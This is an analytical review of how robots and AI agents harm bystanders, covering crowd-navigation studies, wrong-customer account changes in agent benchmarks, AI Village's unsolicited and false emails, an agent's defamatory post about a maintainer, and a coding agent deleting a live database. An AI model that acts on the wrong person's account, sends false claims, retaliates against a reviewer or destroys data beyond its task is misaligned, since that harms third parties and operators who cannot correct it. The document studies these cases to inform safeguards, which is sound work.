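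Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, trained one set of policies among reactive people, who steer around the robot, and another among non-reactive people, who ignore it. They then tested both sets in both kinds of crowd. Each run put the robot among 20 people in a square 12 metres across. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

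| Training crowd | Tested among reactive people | Tested among non-reactive people |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.93% | 49.52% |
| Non-reactive | 0.08% | 2.93% |

Policies trained among reactive people reached the goal in 99.07% of runs when people reacted, but in only 50.48% when they didn't. Policies trained among non-reactive people reached it in 96.93% of runs when people didn't react. The reactivity gap, which is the rise in a policy's collision rate when people stop reacting, was almost 49 percentage points for the first set of policies and about 3 for the second.

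Nobody could run this experiment on Sanchez Street. When simulated people do not react to the robot, *a*, the chance that a person avoids the harm, is zero, so the collision rate equals *e*, the rate of dangerous encounters. The first set of policies created about 50 dangerous encounters per 100 runs, and the second about 3. These figures and the results among people who react suggest that the reactive people avoided 97% or 98% of the danger in both cases. This estimate is rough because people who react also take different paths, but it shows how a policy can have a collision rate below 1% while putting someone in danger on every second trip.

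### Allowing for bad forecasts

Training among non-reactive people was only part of the method that Yao and colleagues used. Their robot also predicts where each person will be at each of the next five time steps, and it keeps track of how wrong those predictions have been. The technique is called adaptive conformal inference. Around each predicted position the software draws a circle that should contain the person 90% of the time. When she turns up outside the circle, the circle grows, and when she turns up inside, it shrinks:

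new radius = old radius + γ × (miss − 0.1)

Here "miss" is 1 if she was outside the circle and 0 if she was inside, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ at 0.1, a miss adds 9 centimetres and a hit removes 1, so the radius stays steady when about one prediction in ten misses. The software runs three versions with different speeds and favours whichever has been working best. In tests, the circles contained the person between 90% and 92% of the time.

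The robot therefore leaves more room around someone who walks erratically, whether or not it can identify the cause. However, the circles need a few observations to adjust, so they are least reliable for a person who has just come into view.

Yao and colleagues then limited how far the robot could intrude on these circles. Ordinary training combines everything into one score, so a robot can still score well after a close pass if it saves enough time. The researchers instead scored intrusions separately and set a limit on the average intrusion score per run. Whenever the average exceeded the limit, training gave intrusions more weight. With the limit at 0.4, the intrusions on an average run could total 16 centimetres, for example 2 centimetres at each of eight time steps.

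Without the circles or the limit, 7.33% of runs among non-reactive people ended in a collision. Adding the circles reduced this to 5.92%, and adding the limit as well reduced it to 2.93%. So most of the benefit came from the limit, which told the robot what to do about its uncertainty. Raising the limit from 0.4 to 1.2 cut the average journey from 18.5 seconds to 13.0 but increased the collision rate from 2.80% to 6.24%.

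### Estimating who will react

A policy built on the assumption that nobody will step aside makes a robot take long detours, even when everyone is willing to move. In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) try to recover the lost time by estimating which people will react. They build the robot's behaviour in three stages.

The researchers start with the cautious policy from Yao and colleagues, trained among non-reactive people, and freeze it. They then train a small correction in a crowd where everyone reacts, which makes the robot bolder. The correction has about 3,500 adjustable numbers, while the policy has 2.5 million. Finally, they use correct labels from the simulator to train an estimator, which uses about two seconds of each person's movement to estimate the probability, *b*, that the person is reacting to the robot. They let the robot drive using these estimates,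 collect the situations it gets into, and train the estimator on those too, which raises its accuracy from 77% to 85%.

On the move, the robot combines the estimates into a single adaptation scale, κ. It gives each person a weight, *w*, that is largest for people who are close and straight ahead:

*w* = (1 − distance / 5 metres) × cos(½ × angle from the robot's heading)

People more than 5 metres away get no weight. The robot then takes the weighted average of the estimates, *m*, and adjusts it:

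*m* = (sum of *w* × *b* + ε) / (sum of *w* + ε)

κ = η*m* / (η*m* + (1 − η)(1 − *m*))

The constant ε is tiny and matters only when nobody is near. The designer chooses η. Setting it to 0.5 leaves the average unchanged, and a lower value makes the robot more cautious. The robot adds κ times the correction to the cautious policy, so it is fully cautious when κ is 0 and fully cooperative when κ is 1.

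Because κ is an average, it can be high even when the person closest to the robot is unlikely to react. Suppose a child stands 1 metre ahead of the robot, and the estimator correctly gives her only a 10% chance of reacting. Three adults stand 2 metres ahead, each with a 90% chance. The child's weight is 0.8 and each adult's is 0.6, so κ is 0.65, and the robot moves nearly two-thirds of the way towards its cooperative behaviour even though the child directly in front of it is unlikely to react. Setting η to 0.3 would lower κ to 0.45. Using the lowest estimate among the people nearby, instead of the average, would lower κ to 0.1.

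With nobody in range, κ is 1. The robot is therefore at its boldest just before someone steps out from behind a parked van.

The estimator was right 84.78% of the time on average across five types of crowd. A competing method, which also needed to know where each person was going, was right 72.16% of the time. The more dangerous mistake is a false positive, in which the robot expects a non-reactive person to react. In crowds where nobody reacted, the estimator made this mistake 12.6% of the time, less than half as often as the competing method. In mixed crowds, false positives made up 7.0% of all judgements, but only half the people were non-reactive, so the estimator misjudged about one in seven non-reactive people. When people switched between reacting and not reacting, it misjudged about one in five.

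It did worse on recordings of real pedestrians near a moving robot, with a balanced accuracy of 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. The task may be inherently hard, because a person who has had no reason to change course looks much like one who never will.

### Who gains and who pays

Santjoko and colleagues compared their adaptive policy with the cautious policy it is built on and with another that had trained in all five types of crowd without estimating anyone's reactivity. Each cell gives the share of runs that ended in a collision and the average length of the successful runs.

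| Crowd | Cautious | Adaptive | Varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reacts | 0.00%, 16.19 m | 0.72%, 11.01 m | 0.16%, 13.92 m |
| Nobody reacts | 2.80%, 16.52 m | 4.48%, 15.80 m | 7.84%, 15.05 m |
| Half react, mixed together | 1.36%, 16.55 m | 3.92%, 13.64 m | 3.20%, 14.64 m |
| Half react, in separate areas | 2.88%, 15.40 m | 5.12%, 12.98 m | 2.40%, 14.65 m |
| People switch | 1.12%, 16.44 m | 5.52%, 14.13 m | 2.72%, 14.65 m |

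The adaptive policy shortens the robot's path by about a third when everyone reacts, but when nobody reacts it saves less than a metre and increases collisions by 60%. A street is more like one of the last three crowds, where the adaptive policy collided about two to five times as often as the cautious one. It also collided more often than the policy with varied training, though it took shorter paths.

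When nobody reacted, the robot using the cautious policy hit someone on one trip in 36, which is too often for any company to run it as a delivery robot. The simulated crowds are deliberately difficult, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the collision rates themselves. In the mixed crowd, the adaptive policy saved about 3 seconds per run. Over 1,000 runs, it would save 49 minutes and cause about 26 more collisions, which is less than two minutes saved per extra collision. In the crowd where people switched, it saved less than one minute per extra collision.

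The operator saves those minutes, and a customer may get a warmer meal. Pedestrians who can step aside may also benefit a little, since the robot is out of their way sooner. But the path may be shorter partly because people make room, and the researchers measured only the robot's journey, not how far people walked to get around it. They also don't report which pedestrians the robot hit. Since reactive people steer away, most of the extra collisions in mixed crowds were probably with people who don't react.

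Better estimates would prevent only some of the extra collisions. When the researchers gave the robot the simulator's own labels, so that it knew who would react, it still collided in 3.28% of runs in the mixed crowd, compared with 3.92% using its own estimates and 1.36% for the cautious policy. The remaining difference comes from how the robot used the information, and averaging is a likely cause. In the crowd where people switched, a robot with κ fixed at 0.2, which estimated nothing, collided in only 1.36% of runs and had an average path of 14.78 metres, keeping most of the cautious policy's safety and a good part of the reduction in path length.

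An adaptive policy may be reasonable in a warehouse where everyone nearby is a trained adult. On a public pavement, the cautious policy seems better because it delays the operator by a few seconds and protects the people who are least able to get out of the way. The main objection is that a pavement may be too narrow for a detour, in which case the robot has to wait and may block the way.

### Mixing reactive and non-reactive people

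Another option is to train the robot in a simulated crowd that becomes less responsive over time. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated person an individual probability of responding to the robot, and they can respond only when it is in their field of view. The average probability starts at 80% and drops each time the robot is succeeding consistently, until nobody responds. The robot learned faster and more steadily this way than when it trained with a fixed, difficult crowd from the start.

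Shen and colleagues then tested seven methods in crowds where people responded 70%, 50% or 30% of the time. Every method had more collisions as people responded less. The collision rate rose from 1% to 6% for their own policy, from 3% to 22% for ORCA, and from 10% to 22% for one of Chen and colleagues' policies. Shen and colleagues' policy was the safest in all three crowds, but it also used a different neural network, so the comparison doesn't show how much the mixed training contributed. They also didn't report results for a crowd where nobody responds.

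Researchers have also applied mixed training to driving. They often train driving software in recorded traffic, where the other cars repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the learner. This differs from training a robot among people who cannot see it, because the recorded drivers had already reacted to the car that made the recording. If one of them slowed to let that car merge, the same gap appears in every replay. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, warn that software can learn to wait for a gap that is guaranteed to appear.

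Researchers trained driving models with replayed traffic, which does not react, with simulated traffic that does, and with an equal mix of the two. When the models updated their plans once a second, they collided in 2.24%, 2.10% and 2.00% of tests respectively. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, and the mix's advantage disappeared when the models updated twice a second.

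In the first second of a test, models trained with reactive traffic had over 23% fewer collisions than those trained with replays, but in the last two seconds of the six-second test, the models trained with replays did better. Yadav and Meisen suggest that their simulated drivers became passive as a scene went on, whereas the recorded drivers stayed assertive. If so, a car trained with reactive traffic learns to negotiate, but it can also learn to rely too much on other drivers giving way. All the tests used replayed traffic, so they don't show how the models would do among drivers who respond.

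### Simulated people and real ones

People in an invisible crowd ignore the robot, but they still move in ways that make them easier to avoid. They steer smoothly around one another and keep walking towards a goal, though that goal may change. When Yao and colleagues let 20% of the people walk at up to 2 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed, their best policy's collision rate rose from 2.93% to 12.75%. The policies they compared it with did worse, and those that also used reinforcement learning had collision rates between 23% and 30%. Fast-moving people, such as a child running for a bus, are therefore hard to avoid even for a robot that expects no cooperation.

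Recordings of real people are harder still for robots. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on scenes from a standard set of pedestrian recordings. When simulated people replaced the recorded ones and reacted to the robot, none of the methods had a collision. When the recorded people repeated their walks regardless of the robot, collision rates ranged from 9% to 71%. The highest rate came from a policy by Chen and colleagues that had reached its goal every time in their invisible crowd. Zhu and colleagues had retrained it for a robot that steers differently, which may explain part of the drop. Replays can also be unfair, since a recorded person may walk into a robot from behind. Even so, the experiment shows that testing with people who react to the robot can hide large differences in how well methods avoid collisions.

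Simulations can also overstate how well a robot performs. Li and Garcke found that a common version of the simulator had no walls, so a robot could leave the square, go around the crowd and still count as successful. Robots did this in 16% to 32% of successful runs, depending on the method. When Li and Garcke added walls and retrained an established method, its success rate was about 75%, compared with a published 87%. Cautious policies may benefit especially from open space, because they learn to go around everybody. Santjoko and colleagues show their cautious robot taking such a detour around a whole crowd, which it could not do on a pavement between a wall and a road.

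Physical trials have been few and undemanding. Yao and colleagues drove a small robot among people on a large outdoor terrace and report that it slowed down and passed behind someone, but they don't give a collision rate. Santjoko and colleagues ran their adaptive policy on a real robot 30 times without a failure, but the pedestrians were virtual, and the researchers told the robot which ones would react. They also demonstrated it with real people, whom they told to either yield or keep walking. Nobody has yet shown that the robot can identify, without being told, which strangers will get out of its way.

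Zhu and colleagues went furthest, sending their robot across a busy science museum 20 times during a holiday with no collisions. That result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. For the trial to go ahead, a supervisor had to hold the robot's handle whenever it moved, so visitors were making room for a member of staff as well as a machine.

In the recordings that Santjoko and colleagues used to check their estimator, 59 of the 226 labelled pedestrians avoided the moving robot, 149 showed no particular response, and 18 were drawn towards it. The researchers left out those 18 because their method distinguishes only between people who give way and people who carry on.

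## Software agents that act on people who cannot see them

Software agents are AI systems, usually based on a language model, that act through tools such as email, databases and web browsers. They often have no contact with the people they affect. A robot's sensors can detect a pedestrian who never looks up, but a bystander may appear to a software agent only as a name in a list of search results.

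Suppose two women called Sophia Silva have booked flights with the same airline. One asks the airline's AI agent to cancel her reservation, and it cancels the other woman's. The other woman may not find out until she reaches the airport. The airline's records may show only that the customer cancelled, which would give her no reason to suspect an AI system. If she does suspect one, she has to work out whose it was, since airlines, travel sites and private individuals all use them. Then she has to reach someone who can restore the booking before the airline sells her seat.

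People can usually see a car coming, they know what happened if it hits them, and its number plate leads to an owner. People affected by a software agent may lack this information. A car also encounters only a few people at a time, whereas a software agent can repeat a mistake across many accounts before anyone checks. Suppose a hypothetical agent handles 10,000 requests a day, one in 1,000 brings up the account of someone else with the same name, and the agent changes that account a quarter of the time. It would change an average of 2.5 wrong accounts a day, or about 75 in a month if nobody noticed.

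The bystander cannot avoid the harm when the agent acts. Software has one advantage over cars, because a company can often restore a cancelled booking or a deleted file. But someone with the power to restore it has to notice in time.

### Changing the wrong customer's record

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested requests like Sophia Silva's. The researchers gave 36 language models 16 kinds of task, each with a search tool and one irreversible action, and later ran some of the tests on three of the newest models. When two records fitted the request equally well, the agent had no basis for choosing between them and should have asked which one the user meant. The researchers varied how much the search revealed about the second record. The table shows how often the agents went ahead without asking.

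| What existed and what the search showed | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One record, shown | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two records, only the first shown | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two records, the first shown with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two records, the first shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two records, both shown | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier models could report the count correctly when the researchers asked about it separately, but many still acted on the one record in front of them. When the search gave a count, the newest models always opened the second record and then never acted. When nothing pointed to a second record, they acted about as often as if there had been only one.

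More caution can't fix that last problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent can't look up anything that distinguishes a case with one matching record from a case with two, it must act equally often in both until it asks a question. Telling the agent to be careful will therefore prevent correct cancellations as often as doubtful ones. In the tests, telling agents to do only what the user's words authorised had roughly this effect when the search showed just the first match.

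The researchers also used tau-bench, a widely used test in which an agent handles customer service for a simulated shop. One of its tools finds customers by name and zip code and returns the first match. No two of the 500 customers in the released data share both, so the original test could not expose the danger of acting on the wrong customer's account. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks and ran them with 13 earlier models. When the added customer came first in the database, the agents changed that person's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without first questioning whether they had the right account. Two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol, did so in 18 of 80 conversations.

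Three other versions of the tool did better. One returned every match, and another did the same but hid part of each house number. The third withheld all the accounts until the user gave a street address that matched one of them. In these runs the simulated customer knew the address and gave it if asked. Except in the first and last rows, each figure is an average of runs where the added customer came first in the database and runs where they came second.

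| Lookup | Wrong account changed | Other customer's details leaked | Other customer's street named | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one customer exists | – | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, house number partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Street address required | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

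Returning every match prevented most of the wrong changes, but the agents often read both profiles to tell the customers apart and then repeated details from the wrong one. Hiding the house numbers nearly eliminated wrong changes, but the agents then read out the matches so the user could choose, which told one customer what street the other lived on. That could be much worse than a cancelled order for someone hiding from a violent former partner who knows her name and zip code.

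Requiring the street address worked best, and it did not reduce the number of completed tasks. The zeros follow from the design, provided the customer is truthful and knows the address. Anyone else who knows the address would get through, so a real shop would need proper authentication as well, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

Relying on instructions for safety reduced task completion far more. The researchers had the tool warn that other customers might match, and added a sentence to the shop's policy saying that such a match did not identify anyone. The two newest models then made no changes at all, right or wrong. Even when only one customer existed, they completed 2 of 80 tasks, down from 67. This overstates the loss for a real shop, because the policy left email as the only way to identify these customers, and the simulated customers had no email address to give.

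The experiment shows what happens after two customers have been mistaken for each other, but it gives little evidence of how often that occurs. Of 418 lookup tools the researchers surveyed, only four clearly returned just the first of several matches, and three of those were in benchmarks. Most tools that limit their results show at least ten, so two customers with the same name would both appear. A company with a dozen customers called Maria Garcia could still have trouble, because about two in five of the tools that limit results outside the benchmarks did not indicate that they had left out matches.

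Zhao and colleagues also propose that an agent may act only if every assumption behind the request meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it is true, the user has settled the doubt, or the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. This standard is sensible for protecting users, but it lets a user settle the doubt by authorising the action as it stands, and nobody has to tell the other Sophia Silva. The agents often didn't tell users about the doubt either. When the action was reversible, 11 of the 12 agents that acted despite a count of two mentioned the doubt in at most half of those runs.

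### Unsolicited emails from AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue open-ended goals. For the week of 22 December 2025, its organisers asked ten agents to do random acts of kindness and to count an act only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a log with a machine-written summary labelled as possibly inaccurate, describes the agents sending hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and teachers and carefully tracking how many they sent. By Christmas Day one agent had recorded 157 acts of kindness, though the summary mentions only one warm reply, from a woman with a chair-caning business.

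One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and responded furiously on social media. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) uses the agent project's public records to reconstruct how an agent found Pike's address in the history of a software project. Two other well-known programmers complained directly, including Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, who wrote only "Stop."

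Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails and probably should have done so sooner. He thought the emails had wasted little time. The team then also barred the agents from commenting on or contributing to outside software projects. Willison objected that a person should make every decision to take up a stranger's time.

This harm was easier for bystanders to deal with than most harms from software. Recipients could see the emails, which stated that an AI system had sent them and gave the project's web address. The organisers read the complaints and acted on them within days. Even so, Willison saw people blaming Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment, because the email to Pike carried the name of its model, Claude Opus 4.5. The complaints could also only prevent further emails, since everyone who complained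 had already received one.

AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes earlier emails from the same project. Over two weeks, agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of them containing false statements. Heifer International had turned down the agents' tool for checking eligibility for benefits, but the agents claimed in emails to other charities that Heifer had validated it. This problem is harder because Heifer, the bystander, had no way to object to claims about it in messages to other people.

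Only a few dozen of those emails reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. By December, at least one agent was finding real addresses. The agents' incompetence had partly protected strangers in the autumn, and that protection disappears as agents improve.

### Requests that strangers have to answer

Many of the messages agents send need a reply. Bhatt, in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, mentions a report that one person's agent telephoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. If each call took two minutes, restaurant staff spent over two and a half hours on the question, while the person who wanted to know spent almost no time. Someone calling personally would probably have given up after five or six restaurants. The caller's own time used to limit how much of other people's time they could take, and an agent removes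 that limit.

Bhatt, who studies AI at the University of Cambridge, argues that asking a person is nearly always the safest choice for the agent, but the burden falls on whoever answers. People who reply quickly may also get more requests. In his hypothetical example, an agent needs its user's Social Security number while the user is in a meeting. It calls the user's mother, who knows the number and usually picks up, though she did not install the agent or agree to help it.

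This complicates the advice that a careful agent should ask when in doubt. If it asks its own user, the person who benefits also does the work of answering. If it asks the user's mother, a colleague or 80 restaurants, it reduces one risk to outsiders but places a smaller burden on more of them. Bhatt relies on anecdotes and imagined cases, so his essay doesn't establish how large that burden is today. A single call to a restaurant about an allergy is reasonable, whether a person or an agent makes it.

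Some unsolicited messages may even be useful to their recipients. In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published one in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. It came from a self-described autonomous AI agent that had surveyed the traps websites hide in sign-up forms to catch machines. The first commenter suggested spreading the word online that Schneier doesn't answer emails from AI agents.

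### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting tool with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent then looked into his background and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent presented invented details as fact.

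Shambaugh knew that an agent had probably written the post, but he could not find out who ran the agent. It used OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install on their own computer, so no company could switch it off for him. He could only answer in public, to a larger audience than most people have, and ask the operator to get in touch. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute still took the agent's side.

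He also worried that a future employer might ask a chatbot to review his application, and that the chatbot might find the post and repeat its accusations. If the employer turned him down because of them, he might never learn why.

The operator came forward after six days, still anonymously. Nobody has explained why the agent kept running in the meantime. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh quotes the operator as saying they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. The operator had told the agent to blog often and, when it reported comments on its work, usually told it to respond without asking. After the attack drew criticism, the operator's only correction was to tell the agent "you should act more professional". The operator described the project as a social experiment and apologized to Shambaugh "if" it had harmed him.

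The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Without full logs, these are educated guesses. Whether the operator intended the attack hardly matters to the person under attack, but it affects the remedy. An operator who wants to smear someone has to be deterred, whereas an inattentive one mainly needs a system that holds posts about real people until somebody has read them.

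### A deleted database

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings for car-rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, one of its coding agents (the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) ran into a login problem on a test system and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent used a credential it had found elsewhere, which gave it far more access than the task required. The volume turned out to hold the company's live database. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the company's usual backups.

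Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, says that people arrived on Saturday morning to collect their rental cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. Some firms that had joined recently were missing from the database but were still paying for the service.

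The hosting company, Railway, recovered the missing data, and Crane confirmed this on 27 April. Tom's Hardware had by then seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the route the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to that route too, so that what its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) calls "an overeager agent" can't destroy data in a single step.

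A person waiting for a rental car was two companies away from whoever was running the agent. She couldn't have noticed anything before Saturday, and complaining at the desk would not have brought the database back. The delay protects her without her needing to know that PocketOS exists, but only if somebody notices within 48 hours. PocketOS noticed at once because its whole business stopped, but a single missing booking could easily go undetected until the customer turned up.

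Crane published the agent's explanation, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, but the rules had not prevented the deletion. Crane concludes that written instructions can't be the only safeguard. He wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, credentials limited to one purpose, and backups stored separately from the original.

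These are good proposals for a database, where one company controls the means of deletion, but they are harder to apply to an agent with free use of a computer. Willison first thought that AI Village should have cut off its agents' email accounts, but then realised that they could have opened new ones elsewhere. The organisers therefore had to rely partly on instructions unless they also restricted what the agents could do on the web.

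### Making agents visible

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) covers three measures, which are identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time monitoring of what it does, and logs of its activity. Identifiers can inform a bystander directly, while information from monitoring and logs ordinarily goes only to the operator or the companies that supply the agent's tools. Monitoring may still help a bystander by stopping an action before it affects her.

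An identifier is most useful when it leads to someone responsible. The email to Pike named a model and a project, and because of the model's name, some of the anger went to the wrong company. The name "MJ Rathbun" didn't lead to anyone. A registry could work like the one for number plates, keeping the operator's name private but releasing it after a serious complaint. People who run free software on their own computers could still leave the identifier off, so websites would have to turn away agents without one, which would inconvenience some harmless users. Even a perfect identifier would not help the second Sophia Silva, because the agent never sends her a message that could include it.

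In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai compare software agents with human ones, such as a buyer who negotiates for a client. They argue that computer scientists have concentrated on whether an agent does what its user wants, while the law also protects the third party in a deal, who needs to know that the agent is acting for a principal and who that principal is. In US law, a human agent who conceals the principal can usually be held to the contract personally. A software agent has no money and faces no penalty, so the third party has even more need to know who is behind it.

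Riedl and Desai want developers to define honesty in agents to include disclosure, which would help a shop or a restaurant worker who picks up the phone. They also want agents to be loyal to their users, which protects a user whose shopping agent might otherwise favour the company that supplies it. Loyalty protects bystanders less, since a perfectly loyal agent might well call all 80 restaurants. The law sets a limit, because no principal can authorise an agent to break it.

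Logs can help a bystander if someone uses them on her behalf. Willison could trace the email to Pike within a day because AI Village publishes its agents' activity, which few operators do. An airline's staff could find out from a private log why Sophia Silva's booking disappeared, but only after she asked and they looked.

Bhatt proposes that agents log every request they make of a person and what they did with the answer, in records that auditors can inspect. He would also cap the number of requests an agent can make per hour. A cap protects people without any effort on their part, but it applies to each agent separately. If 80 agents each call the same restaurant once, the staff have to answer 80 calls even though every agent is within its limit.

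He also suggests telling people when someone else's agent has built a profile of them, and letting them correct it or opt out. European data-protection law already requires some organisations to notify people whose data they obtain indirectly, but it exempts purely personal and household activities, which may cover much of what a private assistant does. Such notices would reach bystanders but also take up their attention. An agent with access to an address book of 500 people could generate 500 notices, most of them unimportant to the recipient.

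A narrower notice would be more useful. Whenever an agent cancelled a booking or changed an account, the company could write to the contact address already on that account, name itself as responsible, and keep the change reversible for a day or two. Many companies already send such messages when someone changes a password. The second Sophia Silva would learn of the mistake from an organisation that could correct it, while her seat was still available. She would still lose the booking if she didn't read the message in time, so the airline would also need a lookup that told the two women apart.

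## How well notices, opt-outs and appeals protect people

When an airline writes to tell a customer that an AI agent has cancelled her booking, she gets her seat back only if she reads the message, objects, and persuades the airline that the cancellation was a mistake. Companies and governments often count such notices as a safeguard, but they seldom measure how many mistakes the notices correct. A simple formula shows what they would need to know:

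share of errors corrected = *n* × *o* × *s*

Here *n* is the chance that the affected person notices and understands what has happened, *o* is the chance that she then objects, and *s* is the chance that a valid objection succeeds. These are the steps of avoidance grouped into three. If each chance is 70%, people correct only about a third of the errors. The formula also overstates the value of slow procedures because it counts a correction made a year late as a full success.

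### Appeals against refused medical care

Some of the best figures on objections come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that cover about 33 million mostly older Americans under a public programme. Some treatments need the insurer's approval in advance. Insurers increasingly use AI to help review these requests, but the figures don't separate the AI's decisions from the staff's.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reviewed on appeal. Appeals therefore overturned about 93 of every 1,000 denials, at least in part.

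The share of all the denials that were wrong may be lower than about 80%, because people with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed only because a doctor adds a missing document. We don't know how many of the 885 denials that nobody appealed were also wrong. The table shows four possibilities, with every reversal counted as a corrected error and every denial upheld on appeal counted as right.

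| Wrong among denials nobody appealed | Total errors per 1,000 denials | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93 | 100% |
| 5% | 137 | 68% |
| 13% | 208 | 45% |
| 80.7% | 807 | 11.5% |

The appeal figures fit every row equally well, so finding out which row is closest to the truth requires checking denials that nobody appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* did this with a random sample of 250 denials that large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It estimated that 13% of all denials met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them.

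In the same year, people appealed 7.5% of denials and won just over 80% of those appeals, according to KFF. For every 1,000 denials, that is about 60 reversals, compared with 130 errors. Even if every reversal corrected an error, appeals fixed less than half of the errors. The true share was probably lower, since some reversals must have followed new paperwork.

These patients had advantages that most bystanders lack. The insurer had to tell them about a denial, and they had a doctor who could help them appeal. So *n* should be high, and the main weakness is *o*.

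KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices* (2026) finds that large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The new reporting rules don't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so *o* is now harder to track, and the 67% could represent many patients or very few.

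### Noticing a small light

Most laptops have a light that comes on when the webcam is recording. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Somebody's Watching Me?*, tested whether people see it. They told 98 volunteers that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each volunteer spent at least 10 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a video, and then took a short paper test in front of the laptop. During each task, the webcam and its blue light switched on for 10 seconds.

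Afterwards, the researchers asked the volunteers whether anything unexpected had happened. Only 28% mentioned the light or the webcam for the computer task, and nobody did for the paper task. When given a list of possible events, 45% said they had noticed the light during the computer task and 5% during the paper task. The recordings support these answers, since 49% of the volunteers had looked at the camera during the computer task and 4% during the paper task.

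Of the 44 people who reported seeing the webcam's light during the computer task, 20 did not report that the webcam had been recording. Some may not have realised that they could tick both answers, but others probably didn't know what the light meant.

In a second experiment with 81 people, the researchers gave about half of them an extra signal, a large red camera symbol blinking on the screen.

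| What people reported | Light only | Light and symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the signal, computer task | 41% | 93% |
| Said the webcam recorded, computer task | 38% | 25% |
| Noticed the signal, paper task | 5% | 59% |
| Said the webcam recorded, paper task | 5% | 18% |

The symbol made people far more likely to notice something, but it did not clearly improve their understanding. The differences in the second and fourth rows could be due to chance. Some people remembered only red arrows or shapes. A company that tested only whether people noticed the symbol would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

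The volunteers were sitting directly in front of the light, but a bystander would find it harder to notice the small recording light on the frame of camera glasses such as Meta's Ray-Bans. Pixel Envy's *Meta's Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public* quotes Brian X. Chen, a New York Times journalist who took 200 photos and videos with the glasses on trains, on trails and in parks. Nobody looked at the light or confronted him. Some people may have noticed but said nothing because, as Chen pointed out, it would be rude to comment on a stranger's glasses.

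His test was informal, but better measurements are hard to find. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a research survey, notes that one study collected 15 wearers' impressions of what bystanders noticed but did not measure how often bystanders detected the light.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 293 people in China about being recorded by such glasses. Only 41% thought the lights were sufficient. Others objected, among other reasons, that the lights are too small, fade in bright surroundings, mean nothing to people who don't know the device, and are easy to cover. Depending on the situation, 65% to 90% said they would respond to being recorded, most often by avoiding the camera. No more than 13% said they would make a formal complaint. Respondents were imagining scenes in which they already knew about the recording, so their answers give some idea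 of *o* but not of *n*.

According to The Next Web (2026), a woman in London learned that a man had filmed her with his glasses only after the video had tens of thousands of views online, when it was too late to object to anything but further copies.

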